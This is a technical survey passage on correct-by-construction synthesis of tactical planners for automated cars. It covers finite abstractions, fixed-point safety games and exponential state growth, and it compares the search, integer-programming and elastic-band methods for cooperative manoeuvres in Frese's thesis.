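# Formal synthesis of coordinated vehicle manoeuvres with finite abstractions, and the limits of scaling to many vehicles

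## From a driving requirement to a computed strategy

Formal synthesis automatically computes a controller from a model of a system and a requirement written in a formal language. The controller is correct by construction, which means that the requirement holds whatever happens within the model. For road vehicles, the controller is usually a tactical planner, the part of an automated car that makes discrete decisions for the coming seconds or minute, such as when to change lane or whether to stop at a junction. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose manoeuvre the planner decides. Everything the planner does not decide belongs to the environment, including other drivers, the road, and the car's own brakes and sensors where the designer cannot change them.

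The alternative to proof is to drive the car and count accidents. According to figures Krook cites in *Correct-by-Construction Tactical Planners for Automated Cars* (2019), a manufacturer would need 255 million miles without a fatality, or 402 million with one, to be 95 per cent sure that its car is at least as safe as a human driver in the United States. The car must run the same version of the software for all those miles. A proof covers every run of the model, but not anything the model leaves out or gets wrong.

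### Verifying, planning and synthesising

Formal verification starts from an existing controller. An engineer models the controller and its environment and states a property, and a program searches the model's runs for one that violates it. The result is either a proof or a counterexample, and a human still has to fix the code if there is a counterexample. Krook describes a hand-written module that decides when a lane change is safe. Verification exposed several faults in it, one of which was hard to repair by hand.

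A trajectory planner instead computes one course of action for the present situation. Model predictive control is a common form. It repeatedly solves a planning problem over a short horizon and only near the vehicle's current state, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. This keeps the computation small. But a single trajectory usually depends on a single forecast of what the other vehicles will do. If the car ahead brakes harder than forecast, the planner has to start again, and without further argument there is no guarantee that a safe plan still exists.

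Synthesis computes a strategy, a rule that gives an action for every state the vehicle may get into. It must determine whether a safe action always exists and, if so, which one. In *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, Panja and Platzer (2026) address existence by logical proof, working directly with the differential equations of motion. Their method needs a candidate function that marks out the safe region, and they note that unverified candidates are common in practice. The methods below find the safe region by search, but they must first divide the continuous state space into finitely many pieces.

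Synthesis, unlike verification, needs a model that clearly separates the controller from its environment. Krook tried to compute a patch for the persistent fault in the lane-change module by reusing the module's verification model, which did not separate the two. The resulting patch restricted the values that the module's inputs could take, which a planner cannot do on a real road, and left the fault in place.

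### Writing the requirement down

A state records what the model keeps track of at one moment, for instance gaps, speeds and lanes. An action is a choice open to the controller, such as braking or steering into the next lane. Requirements concern whole sequences of states, and the usual language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL). It adds operators over time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": $\Box p$ means that $p$ holds now and at every later step, and $\Diamond p$ that $p$ holds at some step, now or later. For a change from the left lane to the right one, with $g$ the gap in metres to the car ahead and $\ell$ the lane of the ego vehicle, two formulas do most of the work:

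$$\Box\,(g \geq 10) \qquad\qquad \Diamond\,(\ell = \text{right})$$

The first is a safety requirement, which a finite stretch of driving can violate. A single moment with a gap of 9 m is enough. The second is a reachability requirement, which no finite stretch can violate, because the lane change could still happen later. Each is easy to meet alone, since a car that stays far back in the left lane forever satisfies the first and a car that changes lanes without looking satisfies the second. The operator "until" combines the two kinds of requirement. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a small wheeled robot that must stay in bounds and clear of an obstacle until it is near its goal.

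No strategy can cope with other drivers who may do anything, so the designer also writes down assumptions about the environment. The full requirement has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". In ordinary logic, this is true whenever the assumptions are false, so a controller could satisfy it by driving in a way that forces the others to break them. Krook describes a stricter reading that closes this loophole, under which the controller must not violate its guarantees before the others violate the assumptions.

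A strategy is winning if it meets the requirement for every environment behaviour the assumptions allow. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control with Road Grade Preview and V2V Communication* (2018) applies this standard to car following, where the system counts as safe only if the follower can avoid a collision whatever the front vehicle does.

### A gap in five cells

A gap in metres can take infinitely many values, and the search needs finitely many. A finite abstraction supplies them by grouping the values into cells and listing, for each cell and each action, the cells that may come next. Write $F(x,u,d)$ for the next state when the present state is $x$, the controller chooses $u$ and the environment does $d$, and $\delta(q,u)$ for the list of cells that may follow cell $q$ under $u$. Coogan, Arcak and Belta (2016), in *Formal Methods for Control of Traffic Flow*, ask for one condition:

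$$x \in q \ \text{ and } \ F(x,u,d) \in q' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q' \in \delta(q,u)$$

If the real system can go from one cell to another, the list contains that step. An abstraction that satisfies this for all states and disturbances is called safe (also "conservative" or "overapproximating"). Its list may also contain steps that the real system never takes.

For example, an abstraction might divide the gap to the car ahead, the leader, into the cells 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40 and 40+ metres, each including its lower end. The first cell is unsafe. In each step, the leader either shortens the gap by 5 m or leaves it unchanged. The ego vehicle either keeps its speed, which has no effect on the gap, or brakes, which adds 10 m. The gap therefore changes by 0 or −5 m if the ego vehicle keeps its speed, and by +10 or +5 m if it brakes.

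Suppose the gap lies in the 10–20 cell, the ego vehicle keeps its speed and the leader closes in. Every gap from 10 up to 20 m becomes a gap from 5 up to 15 m. A car that started at 12 m is now at 7 m, in the unsafe cell, while a car that started at 19 m is at 14 m and has not left its cell. In the abstraction 12 m and 19 m are the same state, so the list has to contain both results. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

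| Gap now | Ego vehicle keeps speed | Ego vehicle brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0–10 or 10–20 | 10–20 or 20–30 |
| 20–30 m | 10–20 or 20–30 | 20–30 or 30–40 |
| 30–40 m | 20–30 or 30–40 | 30–40 or 40+ |
| 40+ m | 30–40 or 40+ | 40+ |

Following only the midpoint of each cell takes less effort but can miss transitions. From 15 m, keeping speed leads to 15 or 10 m, both in the 10–20 cell, so the table omits the step into the unsafe cell. A controller computed from that table could keep its speed at a gap of 12 m and end up at 7 m. Peper and colleagues count missing transitions among the four typical errors in building abstractions. Another is translating the requirement carelessly. If the minimum gap were 12 m instead of 10 m, the whole 10–20 cell would have to count as unsafe, including gaps of 19 m.

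### Removing bad states until nothing changes

The table defines a game. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the controller picks an action in the current cell and an adversary then picks the next cell from the list. The adversary stands for the leader's choice and the unknown position inside the cell, so rounding errors count against the controller just as hostile driving would. The order of the choices matters because a vehicle that knew the leader's move in advance could keep its speed at a gap of 12 m whenever the leader was about to leave the gap unchanged.

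To solve the game for a safety requirement, let $G$ be the set of cells that are not themselves unsafe. Start with $S_0 = G$ and repeat

$$S_{k+1} = \{\, q \in G \;:\; \text{some action } u \text{ has } \delta(q,u) \subseteq S_k \,\}$$

until $S_{k+1} = S_k$. Each pass throws out the cells in which every action might lead out of the current set. What remains is the largest set from which the controller can keep the game safe indefinitely. Mathematicians call it a greatest fixed point, and *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) uses the same construction. One can equally work from the other side, as *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) does: collect the states from which the adversary can force a bad state within one step, then two, and so on, and take the complement.

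In the example, $S_0$ consists of the four cells from 10 m upwards. From the 10–20 m cell, keeping speed might lead to the 0–10 m cell, which is outside $S_0$, but braking leads to either 10–20 m or 20–30 m, both of which are in $S_0$. The three cells above it pass the test with either action. No cell is removed, so the loop stops with all four cells safe.

Suppose the brakes are weaker and add only 3 m to the gap, so that it still shrinks by 2 m when the leader closes in. A gap of 10 m may then shrink to 8 m despite braking, so the first pass removes the 10–20 cell. A gap of 20 m may shrink to 18 m, which lies in the cell just removed, so the second pass removes 20–30. The third pass removes 30–40 and the fourth removes 40+, leaving the safe set empty. This is correct because no strategy can keep the gap open against a leader who closes in at every step.

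The loop must end because there are finitely many cells and every pass but the last removes at least one. *GenSys* (2021) runs the same loop on infinite state spaces, using formulas instead of lists, and there it may never finish. Once the loop ends, finding the strategy takes little extra computation. For each action, the strategy records the cells where that action cannot lead out of the safe set. With the original brakes, the ego vehicle must brake in the 10–20 m cell and may take any action above 20 m. The car stores the strategy as a lookup table. It measures the gap, finds the matching cell and applies an action that the table permits.

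The guarantee carries over to the real gap because the table includes every real step. Every real drive under this strategy corresponds to a sequence of cells in the table, and no such sequence that starts in the safe set enters 0–10. Coogan and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over for any LTL requirement, although solving the game for richer formulas takes more computation than this loop.

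### What coarse cells cost

At 19 m the strategy brakes unnecessarily. If the ego vehicle kept its speed and the leader closed in, the gap would be 14 m, which is safe for that step and leaves time to brake in the next. The computation rules this out because a gap of 12 m falls in the same cell. Using 5 m cells solves the problem in this example, but requires nine cells instead of five. From 15–20 m, keeping speed leads to 10–15 or 15–20 m, so only the 10–15 m cell forces the vehicle to brake. This refinement is exact only because every change in the gap in the example is a multiple of 5 m, which is not true of real traffic.

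Errors also build up over several steps. If the ego vehicle never brakes, the table contains a four-step path from 40+ to the unsafe cell, whereas a real gap of 40 m, closing by 5 m per step, takes seven steps to fall below 10 m. For safety, this only makes the controller more cautious than necessary. For reachability, it can make synthesis fail. Suppose the ego vehicle has to open a gap of at least 40 m, perhaps to let another car in. The computation starts with the target set and repeatedly adds each cell that has an action leading only into the set. Braking from 30–40 leads to 40+ or back to 30–40, so the set never grows beyond 40+ and the computation finds no strategy for any smaller gap. Yet the real gap widens by at least 5 m with every braking step and gets from 10 to 40 m in at most six steps. The cause of the failure is the loop from a cell to itself. Finer cells remove the loop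 in this example, and Peper and colleagues show how to remove such loops after proving that the real system cannot stay in the cell.

A failed synthesis can therefore mean either that no safe controller exists or that the cells were too coarse to find one. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, resolve much of this ambiguity for monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance always leads to a larger next state. Car following is monotone if states are ordered by danger, with a smaller gap and a higher speed counting as larger. They build two abstractions, one pessimistic and one optimistic. A controller for the pessimistic abstraction also works on the real system, and if the optimistic abstraction has no controller, the real system has none either.

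Their test case is a car that follows a leader whose speed may be anything from 0 to 15 m/s. A grid of 20 gap cells by 14 speed cells, or 280 states, yields a controller that is safe but visibly cautious. With 280 by 60 cells, or 16,800 states, the safe region almost coincides with the exact one, which the researchers could work out analytically for this problem. They then added the leader's speed as a third state variable, with its acceleration as the unknown, and reported results on a grid of 20 by 14 by 14 cells. For these two cars in one lane, a three-dimensional grid as fine as the accurate two-dimensional one would need about a million states.

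### Counting the states of a lane

A lane with $M$ cars has $M-1$ gaps. If each gap has five cells, and the model has to record all of them at once, the number of abstract states is

$$5^{M-1}$$

which is 625 for five cars and 1,953,125 for ten. With the nine cells that cured the needless braking at 19 m, ten cars have about 387 million. And the example still has no speeds in it. It treats braking as worth 10 m at any speed, even for a car that is already standing still. Five speed bands per car multiply the count by $5^M$, which brings five cars up to the 1,953,125 states of ten cars without speeds, and ten cars to about 19 trillion. A choice of two lanes for each car adds a further factor of up to 1,024 for ten. Joint actions multiply in a similar way as more of the cars come under the planner's control.

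The bottleneck is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. The fixed-point loop runs in time polynomial in that number. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives the example of a grid with 101 points per coordinate, which has 10,201 points in two dimensions and more than $10^{12}$ in six, where storing a single number per point already takes several terabytes. Three cars in one lane, each with a position and a speed, have six coordinates. In Krook's work, one synthesis tool nearly ran out of memory with only two cars on a circular road 100 steps long. Dividing the road into 100 m sections would reduce the number of states, but the planner could then never drive closer than 100 m to another car. The computed planner was also specific to its model, so lengthening the road or removing the other car made its decisions meaningless.

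A better partition can reduce the number of cells only so far. In *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) prove a lower bound that holds for any partition. For a fixed accuracy and number of steps, the number of cells must grow exponentially with the dimension of the state. By their formula, halving the typical distance between real and abstract trajectories multiplies the bound by $2^n$ in $n$ dimensions, as it would for a plain grid. The theorem concerns systems without a control input, and it measures accuracy as an average over the whole state space. A driving requirement may need far less accuracy over much of that space. For example, keeping a gap above 10 m requires precision when the gap is near 10 m, but hardly any when it is 80 m.

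Krook points out that synthesis tools can store sets of states as compact decision diagrams, so that the computation needed depends on the size of the diagram rather than the number of states. Some requirements also don't need the product of all the gaps, because the problem can sometimes be split. In a lane of ten cars, each of the nine that have a car ahead gets its own copy of the five-cell strategy, which makes nine tables of five cells. However, the strategy assumes that the car ahead shortens the gap by at most 5 m per step, while a car that brakes under this same strategy shortens the gap behind it by 10 m. The designer therefore has to widen the assumption to 10 m and solve the game again. The safe set still holds in this case because a follower that brakes regains the 10 m, but it would not hold if the follower's brakes were weaker than those of the car ahead. The split also works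 only because the requirement concerns one gap at a time. When a car has to enter the lane between two others, the requirement involves several gaps at once, and the separate tables are no longer enough.

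## Searching every combination of actions for two to six vehicles

When a car moves into a lane between two others, the outcome depends on what all three do, and separate tables for the gaps cannot coordinate them. A single planner that instructs all three cars can try combinations of their actions and pick the best. Frese (2012) developed such a planner and tested it in simulation on groups of two to six cars. The work is a Karlsruhe doctoral thesis defended in 2011, *Planung kooperativer Fahrmanöver für kognitive Automobile* ("planning cooperative driving manoeuvres for cognitive automobiles"). The planner uses search rather than formal synthesis, and it produces one sequence of actions for each car over the next few seconds, with no instructions for what to do if events turn out differently.

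The planner is meant for emergencies. Suppose a car is overtaking two others when a fourth comes the other way. The oncoming car can brake while one of the overtaken cars accelerates and the other brakes, which opens a gap for the overtaking car. Four drivers cannot agree on this in time, and they may have different ideas about which gap to use. In another of Frese's examples, two cars meet in a bend at such speed that they can only avoid a crash by passing each other on the left. In right-hand traffic, both drivers would tend to keep right.

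Every car in the group has sensors, a radio and controls that a computer can take over temporarily. The cars combine their sensor data into a shared picture of the road. A coordinator car computes the plan and sends each car its part and a tolerance within which the plan stays collision-free. The planner uses no probabilities and accounts for uncertainty only by adding safety margins around cars and obstacles. It treats cars outside the group as moving obstacles and assumes they will follow their predicted paths. The environment therefore has no alternative moves, unlike in the five-cell game, where an adversary chose the next cell.

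### Seven actions per car

The planner needs no grid of cells. It describes each car by four continuous numbers, namely its position $(x, y)$, its heading $\varphi$ and its speed $v$, and simulates what an action does to them:

$$\dot x = v\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi = \frac{v\tan\alpha}{l}, \qquad \dot v = a$$

The dots denote rates of change, $l$ is the distance between the axles, and $(x,y)$ is the midpoint of the rear axle. An action fixes the steering angle $\alpha$ and the acceleration $a$. These equations have an exact solution while $\alpha$ and $a$ stay constant, so a simulation step takes little time.

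The tyres limit what a car can do. With $a_{\text{lat}} = v^2\tan\alpha/l$ for the sideways acceleration, $\mu$ for the grip of the tyres and $g$ for gravity, the limit is

$$\sqrt{a^2 + a_{\text{lat}}^2} \;\leq\; \mu g$$

A car that brakes hard therefore has less grip left for steering. At 20 m/s with $\mu = 0.8$, a car with 2.7 m between its axles can steer by only about 3 degrees, even without braking.

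Within this limit there are infinitely many combinations of steering and braking. Frese picks seven:

- drive straight on at constant speed
- drive straight on and brake as hard as possible
- drive straight on and accelerate as hard as possible
- swerve left as sharply as possible at constant speed
- swerve right in the same way
- brake at half strength and swerve left with the remaining grip
- brake at half strength and swerve right in the same way

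Extreme actions like these are optimal when one car has to avoid one moving obstacle. That no longer holds with several cooperating cars, or once the edges of the road matter, but Frese expects these few actions to still leave a lot of room for manoeuvre. The thesis also defines two actions that follow the lane, one at constant speed and one with braking.

### Counting the plans

Each car keeps its action until the next decision point, when it may switch to another. The possible plans form a tree. Its root is the present situation, and every branch stands for one joint action, which is one choice of action for every car. A path from the root to a leaf, where the tree ends, is a complete plan. With $A$ actions per car and $M$ cars there are $A^M$ joint actions at each decision point, so a tree with $T$ decision points has

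$$A^{M \cdot T}$$

leaves. Ten actions, three cars and three decision points give a billion. At 10,000 nodes a second, working through them takes 100,000 seconds, which is more than a day. The following table gives the number of complete plans for the seven actions and four decision points, along with two other counts that matter further on.

| Cars | Complete plans | Pairs of cars | Orders in which to plan the cars |
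|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,764,801 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | about 3.3 × 10¹³ | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | about 8.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 120 |
| 6 | about 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 15 | 720 |

At the same 10,000 nodes a second, searching the tree for four cars would take about a century. The number of plans grows exponentially with both the number of cars and the length of the plan, and one more decision point for four cars multiplies it by 2,401. Finite abstractions also grow exponentially with the number of cars, but their size doesn't depend on the time horizon, because the fixed-point loop covers all future steps at once.

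No algorithm is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Frese cites a 1984 proof that planning is PSPACE-hard even for rectangles that only slide around in a plane. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, for which nobody knows a fast general method. A planner can still be fast on the cases that come up on roads, but to do so it must rule out most of the tree without searching it.

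### Scoring a plan

An LTL requirement is either met or violated. Frese instead gives every plan a loss, a number that is never negative and is lower for better plans. It has five parts:

$$L = L_{\text{coll}} + L_{\text{obst}} + L_{\text{road}} + L_{\text{goal}} + L_{\text{control}}$$

The first penalises collisions between cars in the group, and the second penalises collisions with obstacles. The third penalises leaving the road. Its size depends on what lies beside the road, since driving into a field may be better than hitting another car, while driving through a wall is impossible. The fourth penalises leaving the route, which includes driving on the wrong side of the road, and the fifth penalises harsh braking and steering. The loss does not include right-of-way rules.

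Frese's collision term adds a fixed amount to the loss when a collision begins. If the loss instead grew with the time that two cars overlap in the simulation, several brief collisions could score better than one long one. A variant adds an amount based on the severity of the collision, which it estimates from the angle of impact and a simple model of the cars as masses with springs that crumple on impact. The planner does not model how the cars move after a crash, so it can reliably minimise only the severity of the first collision.

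To put safety first, the planner needs a collision penalty larger than the worst possible total penalty for comfort and route. Otherwise, it might accept a crash to avoid hard braking. With suitable penalties, every plan whose loss stays below a certain threshold is free of collisions. If no such plan exists, synthesis with a yes-or-no requirement would report failure, while the tree search still returns the least harmful plan it can find.

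### Lower bounds from smaller trees

Almost every term in the loss depends on a single car. A car's own actions determine whether it hits a wall, leaves the road or brakes harshly. Only collisions within the group depend on other cars, and each involves just two cars. The large search tree for four cars therefore contains many repeated simulations. For example, if car 1 swerves instead of braking, a naive search simulates car 2 again, even though car 2 ends up in the same place.

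Frese stores these results in smaller trees. With seven actions and four decision points, a tree for one car has 2,401 leaves and a tree for a pair has 5,764,801. Looking up stored results reduces the computation at each node of the large tree, but not the number of nodes. To reduce the number of nodes, the planner computes lower bounds from the same small trees.

Let $L_i$ be the part of the loss that depends on car $i$ alone, and let $n_u$ be the node that the car reaches from node $n$ with action $u$. The lowest loss that car $i$ can still achieve from $n$ onwards, if it ignores the rest of the group, is

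$$h_i(n) = \min_{u}\,\big\{\, L_i(n_u) + h_i(n_u) \,\big\}$$

with $h_i = 0$ at the leaves. The computation starts at the leaves and works back to the root. The same recursion on the tree for cars $i$ and $j$, with the minimum over both cars' actions, gives $h_{ij}$, the lowest collision loss this pair can still achieve. Adding everything up gives a bound for the whole group:

$$h(n) = \sum_{i} h_i(n) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(n)$$

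Every plan that continues from $n$ adds at least $h(n)$ to the loss, because every car and every pair contributes at least its own minimum. The smallest possible addition may be higher than $h(n)$, since the separate minima can rely on different actions.

For example, suppose two cars approach a crossing with one decision left. Keeping speed costs nothing, braking costs 1, and if both keep their speed they collide at a cost of 100. Each car on its own would keep its speed, so $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. The pair can avoid the collision if one of them brakes, so $h_{12} = 0$. The bound is therefore 0, but the best joint plan costs 1. If a fallen tree also blocks the road ahead of car 1, and hitting it costs 100, car 1 has to brake anyway. Then $h_1 = 1$ and the bound rises to 1, which equals the cost of the best plan. The bound is good at detecting costs that a car cannot avoid on its own and collisions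 that a pair cannot avoid. It is weaker when cars can avoid a collision only by taking a costly action, because the pair term leaves out the cost of that action.

Computing the bounds also takes time. Four cars form six pairs, and complete trees for all six would have about 35 million leaves. Frese therefore allows the planner to build the pair trees only to a chosen depth. With two decision points instead of four, each tree has just 2,401 leaves. The bound then omits losses below that depth, so it is weaker but still valid, because losses are never negative. Upper bounds, computed with maxima instead of minima, were of little use. At many nodes at least one action causes a crash or takes a car off the road, so the maximum is enormous and bears little relation to the loss of the best plan.

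### Branch and bound, and A*

The planner can use the bounds in two search methods, both of which find the best plan in the tree. Branch and bound follows one path all the way down to a leaf, which gives it a complete plan and a loss $L^*$ to beat. It then backs up and tries other branches. At every node $n$ it adds the loss so far, $L(n)$, to the bound, and it drops the node with everything below it if

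$$L(n) + h(n) > L^*$$

Suppose the best plan so far has a loss of 5, and the search reaches a node where the loss is already 4. Without a bound on the remaining loss, the search would have to continue, because the rest of the plan might add nothing. If one of the cars still has to brake for an obstacle, which adds 3, the total will be at least 7 and the search can skip the subtree. For four cars, skipping a node after the first joint action removes 7¹², or about 14 billion, complete plans. The search also uses the bounds to try the most promising branches first, so that $L^*$ falls early and it can skip more of the tree. It needs very little memory because it stores only the current path and the best plan so far.

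A* keeps a list of the nodes it has reached but not yet explored, sorted by $L(n) + h(n)$. It repeatedly explores the node with the lowest value and adds that node's successors to the list. The search ends when a leaf reaches the top of the list. The leaf's plan is optimal because every other node on the list has a value at least as high, and no plan below a node can have a lower cost than that node's value.

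This avoids many deep nodes that branch and bound visits before it finds a good plan. However, the list takes up memory, and in the worst case it grows to the size of the tree. A longer list also takes longer to keep sorted, which slows the processing of each node. Frese reports that both search methods benefit considerably from the bounds.

The search can save further time by stopping at the first plan below the collision threshold instead of searching for the optimal one. When a crash is imminent, the plan does not need to be the most comfortable. Later work reduces the computation in other ways, for instance with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples branches instead of ruling them out.

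### What the tree leaves out

The best plan in the tree may not be the best possible plan, because cars can change their actions only at decision points, and only to one of seven options. If four decision points are spread evenly over 4 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 m between decisions, and the tree does not include a swerve that has to begin halfway through that distance.

Frese proves that if a collision-free plan exists, the search will find one once the time steps are short enough, the directions of acceleration are close enough together and the outlines of cars and obstacles are accurate enough. The proof approximates the existing plan by switching quickly between extreme actions, which can imitate any milder action. But if no plan exists, refining the tree can never prove this, because the search can't rule out that a finer tree would contain one.

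Frese considers this result hardly usable in practice, since the computing time becomes prohibitive long before the tree is fine enough. Going from four to eight decision points squares the number of plans, to about 10²⁷ for four cars. In the simulations, the tree search missed solutions mainly because the time steps were coarse. A failed search, like a failed synthesis with coarse cells, can therefore mean either that no solution exists or that the discretisation is too coarse to find one.

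### Planning the cars one after another

The standard way to avoid searching the joint tree is prioritised planning, which orders the cars and plans them one at a time. The first car's plan ignores the others, the second treats the first as a moving obstacle, the third avoids both, and so on. With seven actions and four decision points, each car's tree has 2,401 leaves, so four cars have about 9,600 leaves in total, compared with 3.3 × 10¹³ in the joint tree.

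The result depends on the order of the cars, and $M$ cars have $M!$ possible orders. Trying all 24 orders for four cars produces only about 230,000 leaves, and trying all 720 for six cars produces about 10 million, so the number of orders is not the main obstacle for groups this small.

The main problem is that some situations have a solution that no planning order finds. Suppose two cars, each 2 m wide, approach each other in the middle of a lane that is 5 m wide. Whichever car plans first does so as if the road were empty, so it stays in the middle. This leaves 1.5 m on either side, which is too narrow for the other car. Reversing the order only swaps the cars' roles. A joint planner moves each car to its own side. Frese cites experiments on robots and aircraft in which planning separately also missed solutions that joint planning found.

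Frese accepts the computation that joint planning requires because an emergency calls for the widest possible choice of joint manoeuvres. The thesis also argues on legal grounds that an emergency system should overrule drivers only at the last moment, when nothing else can prevent the accident. A planner that excludes some combinations of actions may have to step in earlier, while its remaining options still work.

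### Planning with linear inequalities

Mixed-integer linear programming, which researchers had already used to keep aircraft apart, plans for all the cars jointly without a tree of actions, and it does not limit cars to seven actions. A solver searches for values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities and minimise some total. In Frese's version, the unknowns are the position, velocity and acceleration of every car at every time step, and the total is the amount of acceleration.

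Avoiding a collision takes more than linear inequalities, because it involves a choice. Car $j$ has to be ahead of car $i$, behind it, to its left or to its right, and one of the four is enough. The model expresses this with variables $b_1, \dots, b_4$ that can only be 0 or 1. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the positions along the road and $d$ for the required distance, the first option reads

$$x_j - x_i + K\,b_1 > d$$

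where $K$ is a very large number. If $b_1 = 1$, the inequality holds wherever the cars are and has no effect. If $b_1 = 0$, car $j$ must really be ahead by more than $d$. The other three options have the same form, and the condition $b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + b_4 \leq 3$ ensures that at least one of them applies.

Every pair of cars needs four such variables at every time step. Over ten steps, that makes 40 for two cars, 120 for three and 240 for four, plus those for obstacles and the shape of the road. In the worst case, each additional variable doubles the work. Frese removes as many as possible before running the solver. For example, if two cars cannot get near each other by a certain time even at full acceleration, their variables for that time are unnecessary.

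A linear model represents the car less accurately. Tracking changes in heading would require sines and cosines of an unknown angle, so the model keeps using the heading from the start of the manoeuvre. That works for fast cars on fairly straight roads and less well in bends or at low speed. The car's outline is also a problem. Aircraft planners usually put a square safety zone around each aircraft, but a square large enough for a car would prevent two cars from passing in neighbouring lanes. One of Frese's remedies is a rectangle that keeps the car's initial direction.

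### Planning with elastic bands

An elastic band is a chain of points that gives a car's planned position at successive moments. Virtual forces between neighbouring points pull or push them towards a smooth motion at constant speed, and these forces rise steeply when the plan exceeds what the tyres can do. Other virtual forces push the points away from road edges, obstacles and other cars' planned positions at the same moment. The program shifts the points until the forces balance, and the resulting positions are the joint plan.

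This method scales well because it never enumerates combinations. Six cars with 20 movable points each have 120 points in total, and the 15 pairs of cars add 300 forces between points at the same moment. One round of shifting evaluates a few hundred forces. Going from five cars to six adds 100 forces between cars, while it multiplies the number of leaves in the joint tree by 2,401.

The chains can miss a free path because they shift a little at a time from where they start and stop when the forces balance. If a car's chain starts slightly to the left of an obstacle, the obstacle pushes it further left. If the only free passage is on the right, the forces prevent the chain from crossing the obstacle to reach it. Frese describes the same defect in the older potential field methods, from which elastic bands developed. A robot that follows the forces can get stuck where they cancel out, even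 though a free path exists.

Two plans belong to the same homotopy class if one can be gradually shifted into the other. Passing an obstacle on the left at 1 m and passing it on the left at 2 m are in the same class, while passing it on the right is in another. Frese regards choosing the class as the main task of cooperative planning, since smoothing a plan within its class is comparatively easy. Elastic bands do this smoothing well. The tree search and the integer program require a lot of computation because they compare different classes.

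### How the four planners compared

In *A comparison of motion planning algorithms for cooperative collision avoidance*, Frese and Beyerer describe the choice of planner as a trade-off between computing time and solution quality. The simulations in Frese's thesis covered crossings, evasive manoeuvres, merging and overtaking with two to six cars, and measured how often each method found a valid plan and how long it took. Prioritised planning was the baseline.

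Frese expected each method to have its own strengths, so that a system might pick one to suit the traffic situation or combine several. The thesis concludes that joint planning has the potential to run in real time. The way each method works determines what limits it and which solutions it can miss:

| Method | What limits the number of cars | Why it can miss a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | combinations of actions over time | few decision points, seven actions |
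| Integer programming | 0-or-1 variables for every pair and time step | simplified heading and outline |
| Elastic bands | forces between pairs of cars | chains get stuck on the wrong side |
| Prioritised planning | number of orders, if it tries them all | earlier cars make no room for later ones |

Computers are much faster today than when these simulations were run, but this raises the limits less than one might hope. With four decision points, each additional car multiplies the joint tree by 2,401, so a computer 100 times as fast could not search the whole tree for even one more car in the same time. The bounds slow this growth, but with no guarantee of how much of the tree they remove. In dense traffic, where nearly every car constrains several others, the sum of separate minima is likely to be far below the true loss, so the search would have to examine more nodes.

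### Keeping the group small

Joint planning becomes unmanageable with many cars, so cars have to plan in smaller groups. In Frese's approach, cars form cooperative groups continuously, before any danger arises, so that they lose no time finding partners in an emergency. Each car belongs to exactly one group.

Distance in metres is a poor guide to who should be in a group. Two cars on opposite sides of a motorway barrier may be 5 m apart and still have nothing to coordinate. Frese instead uses the shortest time in which two cars could meet. If $p(c, m)$ is the shortest driving time from car $c$ to a place $m$ on the road network, the distance between two cars is

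$$d(c_1, c_2) = \min_{m}\, \max\{\, p(c_1, m),\; p(c_2, m) \,\}$$

In one of the thesis's examples, driving from the first car's position to the second's takes 13 time units, and driving back takes 21. But the distance between the cars is 3, because one can reach a place in 2 units and the other can reach the same place in 3.

Each possible group gets a score that combines these distances with three other factors. The score favours grouping cars that are approaching each other over cars that are moving apart. It also favours groups that last for a while, so that cars don't switch back and forth. Groups whose size is outside a fixed range incur a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Finding the best division into groups is hard, since even ten cars can be divided in 115,975 ways. Frese therefore uses a fast approximation, which starts with every car in its own group and repeatedly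 merges the two groups whose union improves the score most.

Groups limit the computing time by ignoring some of the interactions between cars. Each group treats a car in a neighbouring group as an obstacle on a predicted path, even though that car's own group may be about to change the path. Two groups can therefore each compute a plan that avoids collisions on its own predictions and still send their cars into the same gap. Frese considered letting groups overlap or negotiate, but did not pursue it because a car could then receive contradictory instructions and the negotiation would take time. A safe abstraction of a whole traffic situation would have to include these interactions.

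### One plan or a strategy

The tree search guarantees that, within its model, no other plan in the tree has a lower loss than the one it returns. If that plan's loss is below the collision threshold, the cars will not collide, provided that they carry out the plan within its tolerance and everything else moves as predicted. A winning strategy, by contrast, covers every behaviour that the assumptions allow.

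In the five-cell example, a planner that predicts that the leader will keep the gap at 12 m lets the ego vehicle keep its speed, because braking reduces comfort. The gap then becomes unsafe if the leader closes in, whereas the synthesised strategy would already have braked.

Cooperation removes part of this uncertainty. If the leader belongs to the group, the planner controls its actions instead of predicting them. The guarantee is therefore strongest when all nearby cars take part, and it weakens with every driver, cyclist or pedestrian outside the group.

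The loss also doesn't prevent a plan from ending with a car too close to a wall to stop. A car that brakes at 7.8 m/s² needs about 3.6 seconds to stop from 100 km/h, so it is still moving at the end of any shorter plan. The safe set from the fixed-point loop excludes such dead ends, because each of its cells has an action that leads only to other safe cells. A planner can get a similar assurance by continuing every plan until all the cars have stopped, which is one of the extensions in Frese's thesis. Longer plans need either more decision points, which enlarge the tree, or longer intervals between them, which make it coarser.

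## Sampling, grouping and ordering to plan for more vehicles

An exact search of the joint tree has to visit every branch or prove that the branch cannot contain the best plan. Later planners relax this requirement to handle more cars or react sooner. Monte Carlo tree search samples the tree, so it does not guarantee finding the best plan. Manoeuvre templates rule out unworkable joint manoeuvres before the search begins. Prioritised planners search for one car at a time and miss some solutions, but recent ones coordinate 20 cars in simulation.

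### Monte Carlo tree search on a merge

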